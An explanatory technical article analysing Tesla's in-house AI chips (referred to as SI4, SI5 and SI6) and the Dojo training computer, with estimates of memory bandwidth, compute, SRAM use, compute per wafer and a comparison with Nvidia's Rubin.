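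The memory is probably not graphics memory, though. *Elon Musk Shows Off New Tesla AI5 AI Chip* noted in April that other outlets suspected LPDDR5X, a faster version of low-power LPDDR5, and in October Musk called SI5's memory "LP5". The capacity also suggests low-power memory. Packages of graphics memory typically hold 2 or 3 GB, so 12 of them would provide 24 or 36 GB. Tesla was planning 144 GB at the time, or 12 GB per package, which is an ordinary size for phone memory.

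Low-power memory sends data more slowly over each wire, but a package can have 64 data wires instead of 32. The type of memory Tesla uses is unknown, and it changes the total bandwidth by a factor of two. The table shows the possible bandwidths for 12 packages at typical speeds for each type.

| Memory type | Wires per package | Total wires | Speed per wire (billion bits per second) | Bandwidth (GB per second) |
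|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | 32 | 384 | 16 | 768 |
| GDDR7 | 32 | 384 | 32 | 1,536 |
| LPDDR5 | 32 | 384 | 6.4 | 307 |
| LPDDR5 | 64 | 768 | 6.4 | 614 |
| LPDDR5X | 64 | 768 | 8.5 | 816 |

So only the lower end of the original estimate looks realistic, though 快科技 was still reporting the full range in November. SI5 may rival an H100 in arithmetic, but with low-power memory it would have less than a quarter of the H100's bandwidth, which is about 3,350 GB per second with HBM. The lower bandwidth matters a great deal for a language model, which may have to read all its weights again for every word it produces, but little for a network that applies each weight at a thousand places in an image.

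The gain in memory speed from SI4 to SI5 is harder to determine. The news site Briefly listed it as fivefold. If SI4 does use GDDR6, its 16 GB would normally take eight 2 GB packages, with 256 data wires in total. At 14 billion bits per second per wire, a common speed for GDDR6, that makes 448 GB per second. Five times that would be 2,240 GB per second, well above anything in the table. The two 64-wire options would be only 40 to 80 per cent faster than SI4. Either the fivefold figure is wrong or SI4's memory is slower than this estimate.

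Some evidence suggests that SI4 has slower memory. *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설* (박, 2026) says that AI4.5, the planned in-car upgrade of SI4 that Tesla reportedly cancelled in December, would switch to LPDDR5X because it is faster than the memory in the existing product. That would make little sense if SI4 already had eight full-speed packages of GDDR6. But until Tesla publishes the bandwidth of both chips, it remains possible that networks limited by memory would run less than twice as fast on SI5.

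### The memory cuts of October 2026

Tesla originally planned 144 GB of memory for SI5, nine times as much as SI4 has. It dropped that plan at the beginning of October, after the memory manufacturer Micron predicted that each humanoid robot would need more than 200 GB of working memory. IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026) reports that a user on X then pointed out that ten billion such robots would need 2 trillion GB, whereas the world's factories produce about 45 billion GB a year. Musk replied that Tesla was cutting the memory of its next two chips to have enough for Optimus. SI5 would get 72 GB, and SI6 would get 144 GB instead of the planned 216 GB.

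Musk raised the memory figure for SI5 to 96 GB about a day later, on 2 October, because Tesla would otherwise have been the only company using the lowest-density version of LPDDR5, according to cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026). A manufacturer has little reason to keep making a product for a single customer, especially during a shortage, so the lower-density packages might have been harder to get than the higher-density ones.

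| Stage | SI5 | Multiple of SI4 | SI6 | Multiple of SI4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 144 GB | 9 | 216 GB | 13.5 |
| 1 October 2026 | 72 GB | 4.5 | 144 GB | 9 |
| 2 October 2026 | 96 GB | 6 | 144 GB | 9 |
| Slides, as reported in November | Not stated | 6 | Not stated | 8 or 9 |

The second change explains why the slide seems to conflict with the 72 GB that HardverFokusz.hu reported on 3 October. That figure was already out of date, and the slide's multiple for SI5 fits the new one, since six times 16 GB is 96 GB. The multiple matches neither the original plan nor the first cut, so whoever made the slide probably wrote or updated it after 2 October. The new figures were public by then, so this doesn't show that the person worked at Tesla.

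Musk expected the cut to have a "negligible" effect on Optimus because bandwidth, which stays the same, is more likely than capacity to be the limit. Tesla can maintain bandwidth by keeping all 12 packages and their wires and reducing the memory in each package from 12 GB to 8 GB, for a total of 96 GB.

His argument holds for a network that uses all its weights at every step. If SI5 reads 614 GB per second and a robot has to react 30 times a second, the chip can read about 20 GB per reaction. A network that filled all 96 GB would take 156 milliseconds to read once, so the robot could react only about six times a second. Filling the original 144 GB would have slowed it to about four. At 30 reactions a second, the network could not use most of the memory in either case.

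A robot may not need every weight at every step. It could keep a speech network in memory while walking, or a large planning network that it uses every few seconds, so extra capacity can be useful even if the chip can read only part of it at a time. Training also needs memory for intermediate results, and Tesla intends to use SI5 in its training clusters. Musk's "negligible" referred to Optimus, although the headline of IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026) applies it to performance in general. cnBeta warns against judging SI5 by Micron's 200 GB figure, which is an industry forecast, not a specification for Optimus.

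Musk made the same argument in November, when he cut AI4.5 from 32 GB to 24 GB. IT之家 reports that he called memory very expensive and said the chip could hardly have used all 32 GB at its bandwidth. The argument may be good, but he made it only when he had to explain a cut, and Tesla itself had chosen the larger capacities. Capacity can also be a limit, since the driving software had reportedly filled SI4's 16 GB by June, though 24 GB would still have been 50% more than that.

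### Why memory is short

Memory prices began to rise in autumn 2025. Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional* traces the increases to the large cloud and AI companies, which were then setting their data-centre budgets for 2026 and beyond. Micron raised its prices by 30 per cent that September. Reports emerged in October that OpenAI alone planned to take up to 40 per cent of the world's supply of DRAM, the type of memory chip on which HBM, graphics memory and low-power memory are based. A few manufacturers make most DRAM, and the silicon they use for AI server memory isn't available for phones, cars or robots. 박 reports that low-power memory has become scarce for this reason.

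The shortage has also made Tesla's existing chip, SI4, more expensive. According to EconoTimes, Musk said that higher memory and storage prices had doubled its manufacturing cost. If memory and storage made up half the original cost and nothing else changed, their prices must have tripled. If they made up a quarter, their prices must have risen fivefold.

Cutting SI5's memory from 144 GB to 96 GB lets Tesla equip three chips with the memory it had planned for two. Musk has spoken of making a million Optimus robots a year. With one SI5 each, they would need 96 million GB, about 0.2 per cent of the annual memory production quoted on X, compared with 0.3 per cent under the original plan. The world's factories could easily supply either amount, so Tesla's difficulty is the price of memory and competition for supply with customers who order far more.

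## What does "80 times more compute" mean for SI6?

SI6 will probably perform 4,000 to 5,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS), far fewer than the 17,280 to 46,080 that Tom's Hardware estimated. Tom's Hardware counted the whole 80-fold gain over SI4 as extra arithmetic. But that gain is twice the 40-fold gain Musk gave for SI5, which included a fivefold gain from fitting the chip to Tesla's software, and that fitting adds no operations. The lower estimate is also uncertain, because Tesla hasn't said which number format it means.

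### Two readings of the same number

Tom's Hardware got its estimate by multiplying the range guessed for SI4, 216 to 576 TOPS, by 80. The result is as uncertain as that guess, and the only information it uses about SI6 is the factor of 80.

The other reading starts from SI5. Musk has said for more than a year that SI6 will be twice as good. In November 2025 he wrote that it would "achieve roughly 2X performance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*. In March 2026 he thought a single SI6 might match two SI5 chips, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s AI Hardware Push*. A month later he promised "a true doubling of performance", in a post read out in the video *Tesla Just Finished AI5 Chip*. Doubling SI5's earlier figure of 40 gives the 80 on the slides, but doubling the 50 that Musk has since projected would give 100.

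If "80 times more compute" means only that SI6 performs 80 times as many operations per second as SI4, then SI6 would have to be eight to ten times as fast as SI5, which has only eight to ten times SI4's raw compute. That would be hard to achieve without a larger chip or a new process generation. According to Musk's April post, SI6 is the same size as SI5, half of the largest printable area, and Samsung's version of SI5 is already in the 2 nm class.

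The evidence favours reading "80 times" as performance on Tesla's own tasks. SI6 would then have about twice SI5's raw rate, or 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS if SI5 has the 2,000 to 2,500 that HardverFokusz.hu reported in October. The figure compares one SI6 with one SI4. A car has two SI4 chips, so replacing both with one SI6 would improve performance 40-fold at best.

### Where SI5's 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS comes from

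The October report repeated an old figure. In November 2025, TrendForce's *Musk* (2025) gave the same range and called it five times SI4. A month earlier, Notebookcheck had described it as a leak from before Musk's later work on the design. *Tesla's HW5/AI5 Chip*, a blog post on a parts seller's site, names the South Korean news outlet MK as the source. The range therefore comes from a leak about an unfinished design, and the reports that repeat it don't give a number format.

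The figure of 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS for SI5 does fit what Musk has said since. The blog post compares it with about 500 TOPS for SI4. IT之家 also gives 500 TOPS for SI4, along with 32 GB of memory, and gives 144 TOPS for the older HW3. The 32 GB and 144 TOPS are exactly double the values for one chip, so the 500 TOPS presumably also describes a computer with two chips, or 250 TOPS each. SI5 would then have eight to ten times the TOPS of one SI4 chip, which matches the two raw gains Musk has given for SI5.

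### Why the number format matters

SemiAnalysis estimated a much lower figure for SI4 in 2023 by counting its circuits. By its count, the chip has three accelerators, each with the same 96-by-96 grid of multipliers as HW3, running at 2.2 billion cycles per second. At two operations per multiplier per cycle, the three grids together reach about 122 TOPS. That is only 1.7 times HW3's official rating, whereas Musk spoke of three to eight times. If Tesla enlarged the grids, this estimate is too low.

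The table shows what each baseline implies for SI6. The last column uses twice Musk's raw gain for SI5, which is 16 to 20 times SI4.

| Basis for SI4 | SI4 (TOPS) | SI6 at 80 times (TOPS) | SI6 at 16 to 20 times (TOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis' count of circuits | 122 | about 9,700 | about 1,900 to 2,400 |
| Half of the 500 TOPS reported for two chips | 250 | 20,000 | 4,000 to 5,000 |
| Estimate from Musk's comparison with HW3 | 216 to 576 | 17,280 to 46,080 | 3,456 to 11,520 |

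Suppose SI4 has 122 TOPS with eight-bit numbers and SI6 has 4,900, and SI6 is twice as fast with four-bit numbers. Tesla could then quote SI6's four-bit rating of 9,800 TOPS and correctly say it has 80 times the operations of SI4. Both readings of the slide would be true of the same chip.

The lower estimate could also be too high, depending on the number format. Eight to ten times 122 TOPS is about 970 to 1,220 TOPS, so the leaked figure for SI5 would be about right if it referred to four-bit operations. SI6 would then reach 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS only with four-bit numbers, and about half that with eight-bit numbers. One published rating that specified its number format would resolve most of this uncertainty.

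### What is known of the design

The slides put SI6 in the 2 nm class. 快科技 lists three versions of Samsung's 2 nm process that Tesla might use: SF2A, which is qualified for cars; SF2P, which is tuned for speed; and SF2Z, which moves the power wiring to the back of the silicon, leaving more room for signal wires on the front. All three have transistors of the same generation, so the choice would affect speed and power consumption more than the number of circuits.

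Like SI5, SI6 is to be a multi-chip module. 快科技 considers this sensible because Tesla can reuse its experience with SI5 and keep packaging costs reasonable. The SI5 module holds one processor and its memory. An SI6 module with two processors would have twice the computing power estimated here, but Musk promised a doubling within the same half of the printable area, which suggests that SI6 will also have only one.

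The memory will be LPDDR6, the successor to the low-power memory in SI5. Musk said in April that the team had made several concessions in SI5's design to finish it quickly, and that SI6 with LPDDR6 would address them. Mujtaba's *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil* also mentions AI6.5, a further improved version that TSMC would make.

SemiAnalysis confirms that SI4 has 16 GB per chip, so SI6's planned 144 GB is nine times SI4's memory, not eight. The eight is probably a mistake or a literal reading of "8 times more", since 16 GB plus eight times 16 GB is also 144 GB. A whole SI4 car computer has 32 GB, so one SI6 would have four and a half times as much memory.

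The speed of that memory will grow far less than 80-fold. According to SemiAnalysis, SI4 has 128 data wires that each carry 14 billion bits per second, for a total of 224 GB per second, half of what eight ordinary graphics memory packages would deliver. LPDDR6 carries about 10.7 to 14.4 billion bits per second per wire, but about a ninth of those bits are not ordinary data. If SI6 had 768 wires, the most that seems likely for SI5, it would reach roughly 900 to 1,200 GB per second, or four to five and a half times SI4's bandwidth. A network that spends all its time waiting for main memory would speed up by only that much.

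### What the SRAM can do

Tesla plans to address this bottleneck with more SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. In his April post, Musk wrote that about half of SI6's TRIP accelerators would be "dedicated to SRAM". TRIP is Tesla's name for the blocks that run neural networks, and each SI4 has three of them, according to IT之家. IT之家 takes Musk's statement to mean that half of the accelerators will each work with SRAM, but it could also mean that SRAM will replace half of the accelerators, which would leave much less capacity for arithmetic. The first reading fits the rest of the post better, because Musk then describes calculations inside the SRAM, where he expects an effective bandwidth "an order of magnitude" above that of main memory.

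Tesla already uses SRAM that fast. Each accelerator in SI4 has about 32 MB of it and reads 384 bytes from it per clock cycle, according to SemiAnalysis. At 2.2 billion cycles per second, three accelerators together read about 2,530 GB per second, 11 times as much as SI4's main memory supplies. The main change in SI6 must therefore be the amount of SRAM, which Tesla hasn't disclosed. TSMC's 2 nm process fits about 38 million bits of SRAM on a square millimetre. If Samsung's process has a similar density and Tesla uses a quarter of a 4-square-centimetre chip for SRAM, the chip would hold a little under half a gigabyte of it.

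Suppose, with made-up numbers, that SI6 reads 1,000 GB per second from main memory and 10,000 GB per second from SRAM, and has 400 MB of SRAM free for weights. A network with 400 million eight-bit weights would fit entirely in SRAM. Reading all its weights once would take 0.4 milliseconds from main memory and 0.04 from SRAM. If the network uses each weight only once or twice per reading, the arithmetic takes almost no time, so the network would run ten times as fast from SRAM.

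A network with 20 billion weights doesn't fit in SI6's SRAM. The chip can keep 400 MB of it there, but must fetch the other 19.6 GB from main memory every time the network runs. Keeping the 400 MB in SRAM cuts the reading time by less than 2 per cent, from 20 milliseconds to 19.64.

Large networks can still benefit from SRAM if they use some of their data much more often than the rest. A robot might run a 400 MB network for balance 500 times a second and a far larger one for planning every few seconds. Reading the small network from main memory would use 200 GB per second, a fifth of the total bandwidth. Keeping it in SRAM would leave all of that bandwidth for the planning network.

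SRAM is also useful for storing intermediate results. Suppose one layer of a vision network produces 40 MB of results for each camera image, and the next layer needs them immediately. Writing them to main memory and reading them back moves 80 MB. Eight cameras that each take 36 images a second would generate 23 GB of this traffic per second, and 20 such layers would generate 460 GB per second, almost half of the bandwidth in the example. Keeping the results in SRAM eliminates this traffic, regardless of the size of the network's weights.

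But SRAM takes up space that could hold multipliers. Those multipliers would be more useful for a network that applies each weight in thousands of places, because it spends most of its time calculating. If only half of the accelerators can reach the SRAM, a small network that runs entirely inside it could use only half of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

This gives another reason to doubt the high estimate, since SI6 could double SI5's performance without doubling its operations per second. If SI5 spends 60 milliseconds of a task on arithmetic and 40 waiting on memory, making the arithmetic one and a half times faster would cut the 60 to 40. If SRAM and faster main memory also cut the waiting to 10, the task would take 50 milliseconds instead of 100. That would be a "true doubling" with only 50 per cent more raw compute, and SI6 would have 3,000 to 3,750 TOPS.

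### Compute per wafer

In June 2026, after an engineering review, Musk made a different claim, that SI6 might set a record for usable compute per wafer after allowing for yield, according to IT之家 and Liang's *Elon Musk aims for record maximum usable compute per wafer*. A wafer is the slice of silicon on which a factory prints many chips, and yield is the share of them that work. Usable compute per wafer is the number of working chips on a wafer multiplied by the compute of each.

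Small chips do well on this measure. A standard wafer is 30 centimetres across and has room for roughly 140 chips of 4 square centimetres, or 65 chips of 8 square centimetres. If there is one random defect per 10 square centimetres and any defect ruins a chip, about 94 of the small chips and 29 of the large ones would work. The working small chips would contain about 60 per cent more silicon in total than the working large ones.

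Nvidia's Rubin is a useful comparison because it combines two dies of nearly the largest printable size. The 29 working dies are enough for 14 Rubins, which would provide about 245,000 eight-bit TOPS at 17,500 each. The 94 working SI6 chips would provide 376,000 to 470,000 if each has 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS in the same format. SI6 could thus provide about 50% to 90% more compute per wafer than Rubin, even though a single SI6 would have less than a third of the compute of a single Rubin.

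But Nvidia can switch off the faulty part of a large die and sell the rest. If it could use all 65 dies this way, a wafer would provide enough for 32 Rubins, or 560,000 TOPS, and Rubin would be ahead again. Tesla could rescue some of its own chips the same way. Foundries and their customers keep yields secret, so outsiders can't check who holds the record, and Musk would also have to say what he counts as usable.

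Compute per wafer still matters to Tesla, which pays for wafers, can get only a limited number of them, and wants enough chips for large numbers of robots. It measures how much arithmetic the company gets for that money, but not how fast any one robot can react. If Samsung raised the yield from 67 to 80 per cent, SI6's compute per wafer would grow by almost a fifth with no change to the chip.

### How SI6 compares with Rubin

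Tom's Hardware compared its estimate for SI6, 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS, with Rubin, and the result depends heavily on whether those are four-bit or eight-bit operations. If they are four-bit, SI6 would be slower than Rubin for inference, at 35 to 92 per cent of Rubin's 50,000 TOPS. If they are eight-bit, SI6 would match Rubin's 17,500 TOPS at the low end and be more than two and a half times as fast at the high end.

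The second case is very unlikely. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, reports that Rubin has 336 billion transistors. Its two dies have about four times the area planned for SI6. With the same eight-bit performance per unit area as Rubin, SI6 would reach about 4,375 TOPS, in the middle of the lower estimate. It would need about four times Rubin's performance per unit area to reach 17,280 TOPS, and more than ten times to reach 46,080. Rubin also has to handle more precise formats for training and scientific work. A specialised chip on a newer process can certainly do better, but hardly by that much.

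The table uses the lower estimate and assumes that it refers to eight-bit numbers and that the chip runs twice as fast with four-bit numbers. The SI6 figures are estimates, except for the memory capacity. Rubin's power consumption comes from press reports, and its other figures come from Nvidia.

| | SI6 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit operations (TOPS) | 4,000 to 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Four-bit operations (TOPS) | 8,000 to 10,000 | 35,000 for training, 50,000 for inference |
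| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 900 to 1,200 | about 22,000 |
| Power (watts) | Unknown | 1,800 to 2,300 |

The largest difference is in memory bandwidth, where Rubin leads by about 20 times because of its stacked memory (HBM). For a large language model, this matters more than its lead in arithmetic. SI6's SRAM might deliver around 10,000 GB per second, about half the bandwidth of Rubin's main memory, but only for the small amount of data that fits in it.

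SI6 has a better chance of matching Rubin on performance per watt. Rubin performs 7.6 to 9.7 trillion eight-bit operations per second for each watt. An SI6 with 4,500 TOPS would match that if it drew roughly 460 to 590 watts, and beat it if it drew less. Musk has claimed two to three times Nvidia's performance per watt for SI5, and *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) specifies that he meant its use in cars and Optimus robots. These machines usually handle one situation at a time and need an immediate answer. Data centres can process many users' requests together, which lets them use each model weight several times after reading it.

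*«Если кто-то сможет создать чип лучше, я с удовольствием пожму ему руку»* (Jin, 2026) reports that in July Musk called SI6 the most powerful chip in the world for edge computing. Edge computing means running the network inside the car or robot instead of in a data centre, so SI6 would compete there with Nvidia's Drive Thor, a chip for cars, rather than with Rubin. SemiAnalysis expected Thor to have over 2,000 teraflops, again without giving a number format. On the lower estimate, SI6 would have at least twice as much if the formats match, but 快科技 doesn't expect SI6 before 2029, and Nvidia may well have replaced Thor by then.

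Rubin, by contrast, is already shipping, according to ServerNews. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that in Nvidia's tests, Rubin systems produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation when running AI agents that write code. Rubin's four-bit inference rating is only a little over three times that of the older chips, so the ratio of overall gain to arithmetic gain is even larger for Rubin than in Musk's claim for SI6. An 80-fold gain for SI6 on some task is therefore possible with 16 to 20 times the arithmetic. But Tesla has not named a task or a test for SI6, while Nvidia named the task and the system it used for comparison, and ran both.

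## What was wrong with the first Dojo, and what does Dojo 3 change?

The first Dojo calculated quickly and moved data between neighbouring chips very fast, but it was late and had too little memory close to its processors. Tesla kept buying Nvidia chips in the meantime and closed the project in August 2025. Musk revived it five months later as Dojo 3 (D3), which is planned to have stacks of memory beside the processor. This would fix the main technical weakness, but it would also make D3 much more like the chips Tesla already buys, leaving fewer reasons to build it.

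### A grid of small cores

Ganesh Venkataramanan, then the head of Dojo, presented its first chip, D1, at Tesla's AI Day in August 2021. According to TweakTown's transcript, he argued that it is easy to add arithmetic to a training computer, hard to add bandwidth and extremely hard to reduce delays. So his team worked out how far a signal can travel in one clock cycle, at more than two billion cycles per second, and drew a box of that size. They packed the box with wires first, then added arithmetic circuits, 1.25 MB of SRAM and a small programmable processor.

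Tesla calls this box a training node, and a D1 has 354 of them in a grid. Each node passes data directly to its four neighbours, and each hop takes one clock cycle. A node runs four threads, so it can calculate with one set of data while moving the next. With 16-bit numbers, a node reaches 1.024 teraflops and the whole chip reaches 362 teraflops, according to the trade article *More on*.

D1 has no connection of its own to outside memory. It lacks a controller for DDR, the ordinary memory of PCs and servers, and has no cache (Hackaday, 2022). A cache is SRAM that the hardware automatically fills with copies of recently used data. Without one, D1's software has to decide what goes into each node's SRAM and when. At the Hot Chips processor conference in August 2022, Tesla's Emil Talpes defended such omissions, saying that several mechanisms of ordinary processors "do not scale very well" in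 a very large system (Cihak, *A look at Tesla's Dojo supercomputer shared at Hot Chips 34*). Tesla relied instead on SRAM spread throughout the grid and on unusually fast connections.

To keep those connections fast beyond the edge of a chip, Tesla put 25 D1s on one wafer-sized package, which it calls a training tile. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Day Supercomputer Chip Teaser* explains that Tesla needed this unusual package because the silicon layer under Nvidia's data-centre chips could, in 2021, be at most three times the largest printable area, enough for only a few large dies. Power enters the tile vertically, which leaves its four edges free for data. Another tile can plug in at each edge, so the grid continues from one tile to the next.

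In the table, the SRAM figures for a chip and a tile and the tile's power limit come from ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo AI Tile Microarchitecture*. The power figures for the chip and the ExaPOD, Tesla's name for a full system of ten cabinets, are calculated from that limit.

| Unit | Contents | Speed with 16-bit numbers | SRAM | Power, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | One core | 1.024 teraflops | 1.25 MB | Under 2 W |
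| D1 chip | 354 nodes | 362 teraflops | 440 MB | About 600 W |
| Tile | 25 chips | 9 petaflops | 11 GB | 15 kW |
| ExaPOD | 120 tiles | 1.1 exaflops | 1.33 TB | 1.8 MW |

Venkataramanan promised four times the performance at the same cost, 1.3 times the performance per watt and a fifth of the floor space. He didn't name the system he was comparing Dojo with, but Tesla was training on Nvidia chips at the time.

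### A training step on one tile

Suppose Tesla trains a network with 100 million weights on pictures from a car's eight cameras. Training needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the system stores each weight at two levels of precision, along with its latest correction and two running averages that keep the corrections steady. This comes to 1.6 GB, which fits easily in a tile's 11 GB of SRAM.

Tesla's compiler, the program that turns a network into instructions for the chips, assigns each node a share of the weights and places consecutive layers close together. In the forward pass, the nodes multiply the incoming data by their weights and send the results to neighboring nodes, which hold the next layer. Each hop takes about half a nanosecond. In the backward pass, the errors travel through the grid in the opposite direction, and each node calculates the corrections to its own weights.

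The fast links also help when several tiles train copies of the network on different pictures, because the tiles must average their corrections after every step. At two bytes each, 100 million corrections are 200 MB. A tile can send 4.5 TB per second across one edge, so sending them takes 44 microseconds. A typical data-centre connection of 400 billion bits per second would take 4 milliseconds, about 90 times as long.

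The tile has to keep the intermediate results until the backward pass. If each of 20 layers produces 40 MB per picture, one picture needs 800 MB and one moment from all eight cameras needs 6.4 GB, which still fits. But a car has to judge movement, so its network needs to learn from sequences, and a sequence of ten moments needs 64 GB, which does not fit.

Tesla planned for such overflow by putting cards with HBM at the edge of the grid. According to ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo Custom AI Supercomputer at HC34*, one server holds up to five of these cards, which together supply up to 4.5 TB per second. 25 D1 chips share that bandwidth, so each gets at most 180 GB per second. Nvidia's A100, a chip from the same 7 nm generation, has about 2,000 GB per second of memory bandwidth.

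In the example, the tile would have to write about 55 GB to the cards and read it back, which takes 24 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 5 milliseconds if the network uses each weight in 1,000 places per picture. The tile would therefore spend more than three quarters of its time waiting. A single A100 with 80 GB of HBM could hold all the data for the job and finish it in about 154 milliseconds at its rated speed. The tile would be only about six times as fast as the A100, despite having 29 times its rated speed.

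The tile could also discard some intermediate results and recompute them in the backward pass. This saves a lot of memory but requires about a third more arithmetic, and with the usual method this job would still need well over 20 GB.

Six tiles could store everything in SRAM and finish in under a millisecond if the compiler spread the work perfectly. Dojo therefore suited jobs that Tesla could divide among many chips, and Tesla had to divide them well. Tesla said most of its work did run entirely in SRAM, according to ServeTheHome.

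### The other weaknesses

Even a whole ExaPOD has only 1.33 TB of memory. At 16 bytes per weight, that would hold a network of 83 billion weights, with nothing left for intermediate results. A week after AI Day, SemiAnalysis called this far too little for networks with trillions of weights in *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive*. It also thought the shortage explained why Tesla had invented its own eight-bit number format. D1 calculates no faster with eight-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, but the eight-bit numbers take up half the memory.

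By 2023 SemiAnalysis was more positive about D1, at least for Tesla's purposes, because the image networks Tesla used at the time ran poorly on Nvidia's chips and suited D1's mix of arithmetic and communication. But it considered D1 useless for large language models, which depend too heavily on memory bandwidth. D1's strength with image networks has since become less useful to Tesla. Mujtaba writes that Tesla designed SI5 with transformers in mind, the type of network behind language models, so Tesla's software has presumably moved toward them.

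Tesla also had trouble moving data into and across the grid. Byrne reports in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* that Tesla at first couldn't move data fast enough to keep the D1s busy, and made the memory cards and custom network chips partly for that reason. Venkataramanan had described something similar to the cards in 2021, so they weren't purely an afterthought. For long distances, Tesla added a route over Ethernet, the standard data-centre network, which could replace 30 hops through the grid with four. One of the three neural networks Tesla showed at Hot Chips also consumed video faster than a single server could prepare it, so Tesla let more servers share that work.

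Software was also a problem. SemiAnalysis reported in 2021 that Tesla's staff admitted they hadn't solved it, and SemiAnalysis doubted that a compiler could place every piece of a network automatically. Without such a compiler, researchers would have to adapt their networks to the SRAM by hand. A poor arrangement hurts performance more on D1 than on chips with large memories, so the software problem was partly another result of the lack of memory.

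### What Tesla promised and what it used

Musk first spoke of Dojo in 2019. By AI Day in 2021, Tesla had one working tile in its laboratory, and SemiAnalysis expected a full system in 2022 at the earliest. Tesla tried to start volume production several times in 2022 but failed because of faults in the chip and the system. It succeeded in mid-2023.

Tesla relied on Nvidia throughout. In August 2022, Teslarati put Tesla's main cluster at 7,360 A100s, and by June 2023 SemiAnalysis counted about 16,000 A100s and 4,000 older V100s. Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion to build a ‘Dojo’*, reported Musk's view that Tesla wouldn't need to spend the money on Dojo if Nvidia could supply enough chips.

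Dojo lost much of its advantage because of the delay. D1's 362 teraflops are about 16 per cent more than the A100 reaches with 16-bit numbers. But by the time Tesla was making D1 in volume, Nvidia was selling the H100, which reaches about 990.

According to Byrne, Tesla planned to have 13 exaflops of Dojo running by the end of 2023 and 100 by the end of 2024. Reaching 100 exaflops would have taken about 276,000 D1s, or 92 ExaPODs. Byrne equates that with more than 25,000 H100s, assuming 4 petaflops each. An H100 reaches that speed only with eight-bit numbers and networks in which half the weights are zero. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, matching 100 exaflops would take about 100,000 H100s.

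It is unclear how much of this Tesla ever installed, but more is known about its Nvidia hardware. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Tesla's Cortex data centre in Austin had the equivalent of 67,000 H100s. That is about 66 exaflops by the same 16-bit measure, or two thirds of what Tesla had wanted from Dojo by the end of 2024.

Venkataramanan left in late 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, and Peter Bannon, another senior chip designer, was leading Dojo by the time it closed. Musk had been lowering expectations for some time before the closure. In January 2024 he called Dojo "a long shot worth taking" because the payoff could be very high. But he sounded confident again on the earnings call of 23 July 2025, when he said he expected the second generation, Dojo 2, to run at scale in 2026 with the capacity of about 100,000 H100s, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Tesla’s Dojo project is dead. A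 technological gamble ended in resounding failure* (2025).

### Closure and restart

About two weeks after that call, Musk ordered the project to shut down. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg News that Bannon was leaving and that the remaining staff would move to other computing projects at Tesla (*Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort*). About 20 Dojo workers had recently joined DensityAI, a start-up Venkataramanan had founded with two other former Tesla employees. Tesla planned to rely more on Nvidia and AMD for computing.

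Musk gave his reasons on X, writing that it made no sense for Tesla to split its resources between two quite different chip designs, and that SI5, SI6 and their successors would be "excellent for inference and at least pretty good for training". A few days later he added that all paths had converged on SI6, which made Dojo 2 "an evolutionary dead end".

Electrek (2025) was sceptical because Musk had praised both Dojo 2 and Dojo 3 only a month earlier. But he had already suggested his technical reason on the July call, when he said that Dojo 3 and SI6 should perhaps be "basically the same chip". He still expected Dojo 2 to run at scale at that point, so something changed within two weeks. The loss of 20 engineers and then of the project's leader is a likely cause, at least of the timing, because losing much of one chip team gave Tesla a strong reason to concentrate on the other chip.

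Musk announced in January 2026 that work on Dojo 3 had resumed. TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown* reports that he gave it a new purpose, computing in space instead of training driving software on the ground. The project may still have been at a very early stage. Musk listed Dojo 3 among the chips in the works in April, but Basenor's *Tesla Dojo 3 Chip Discussions Begin* reported this year that Tesla was only starting to discuss its design. This is weak evidence, because Basenor sells car accessories and took the news from a post on X, but it is consistent with the roadmap slide, which gives no speed or date for Dojo 3.

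### Stacked memory in place of SRAM

The chiplets, 2.5D and 3D packaging and stacked HBM on the D3 slide belong together, because HBM hardly works without the packaging.

Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* explains why, using the latest standard, HBM4. An ordinary memory module has 64 data wires and delivers 51 GB per second. One HBM4 stack has 2,048 wires, each about as fast or slightly faster, and delivers up to 2,048 GB per second. A circuit board's wiring is too coarse for that many connections, so HBM needs 2.5D packaging. This has wiring at least ten times as dense and puts the stack less than a tenth of a millimetre from the processor. The stack itself is 3D, with up to 16 memory dies connected by copper that runs down through the silicon.

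So "2.5D and 3D" could describe a package much like Nvidia's, in which only the memory is stacked. It could also mean that Tesla wants to stack processor dies, or put an SRAM die under the processor. Either approach would shorten the wiring further but make it harder to remove heat from the dies in the middle. The published descriptions of the slide don't make clear which Tesla means.

Either way, D3 would fix the memory problem. A single HBM4 stack would give it 11 times the 180 GB per second that each D1 could draw from the cards. If D3 had eight stacks, which is only a guess, it could write the 64 GB of intermediate results from the earlier example and read them back in about 8 milliseconds. It could also hold all of them without using five other tiles.

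Most successful training chips have HBM next to the processor, including those from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies that relied mainly on SRAM have been less successful in training. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2021 that Graphcore had more than twice D1's SRAM on each chip and still did badly against Nvidia for lack of memory. Two other SRAM-based designs have found a market in inference, which needs to store much less than training does. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Cerebras now runs inference for OpenAI, and that Nvidia absorbed Groq's chip business in a deal worth 20 billion dollars. Tesla's change therefore looks sensible, though rather late.

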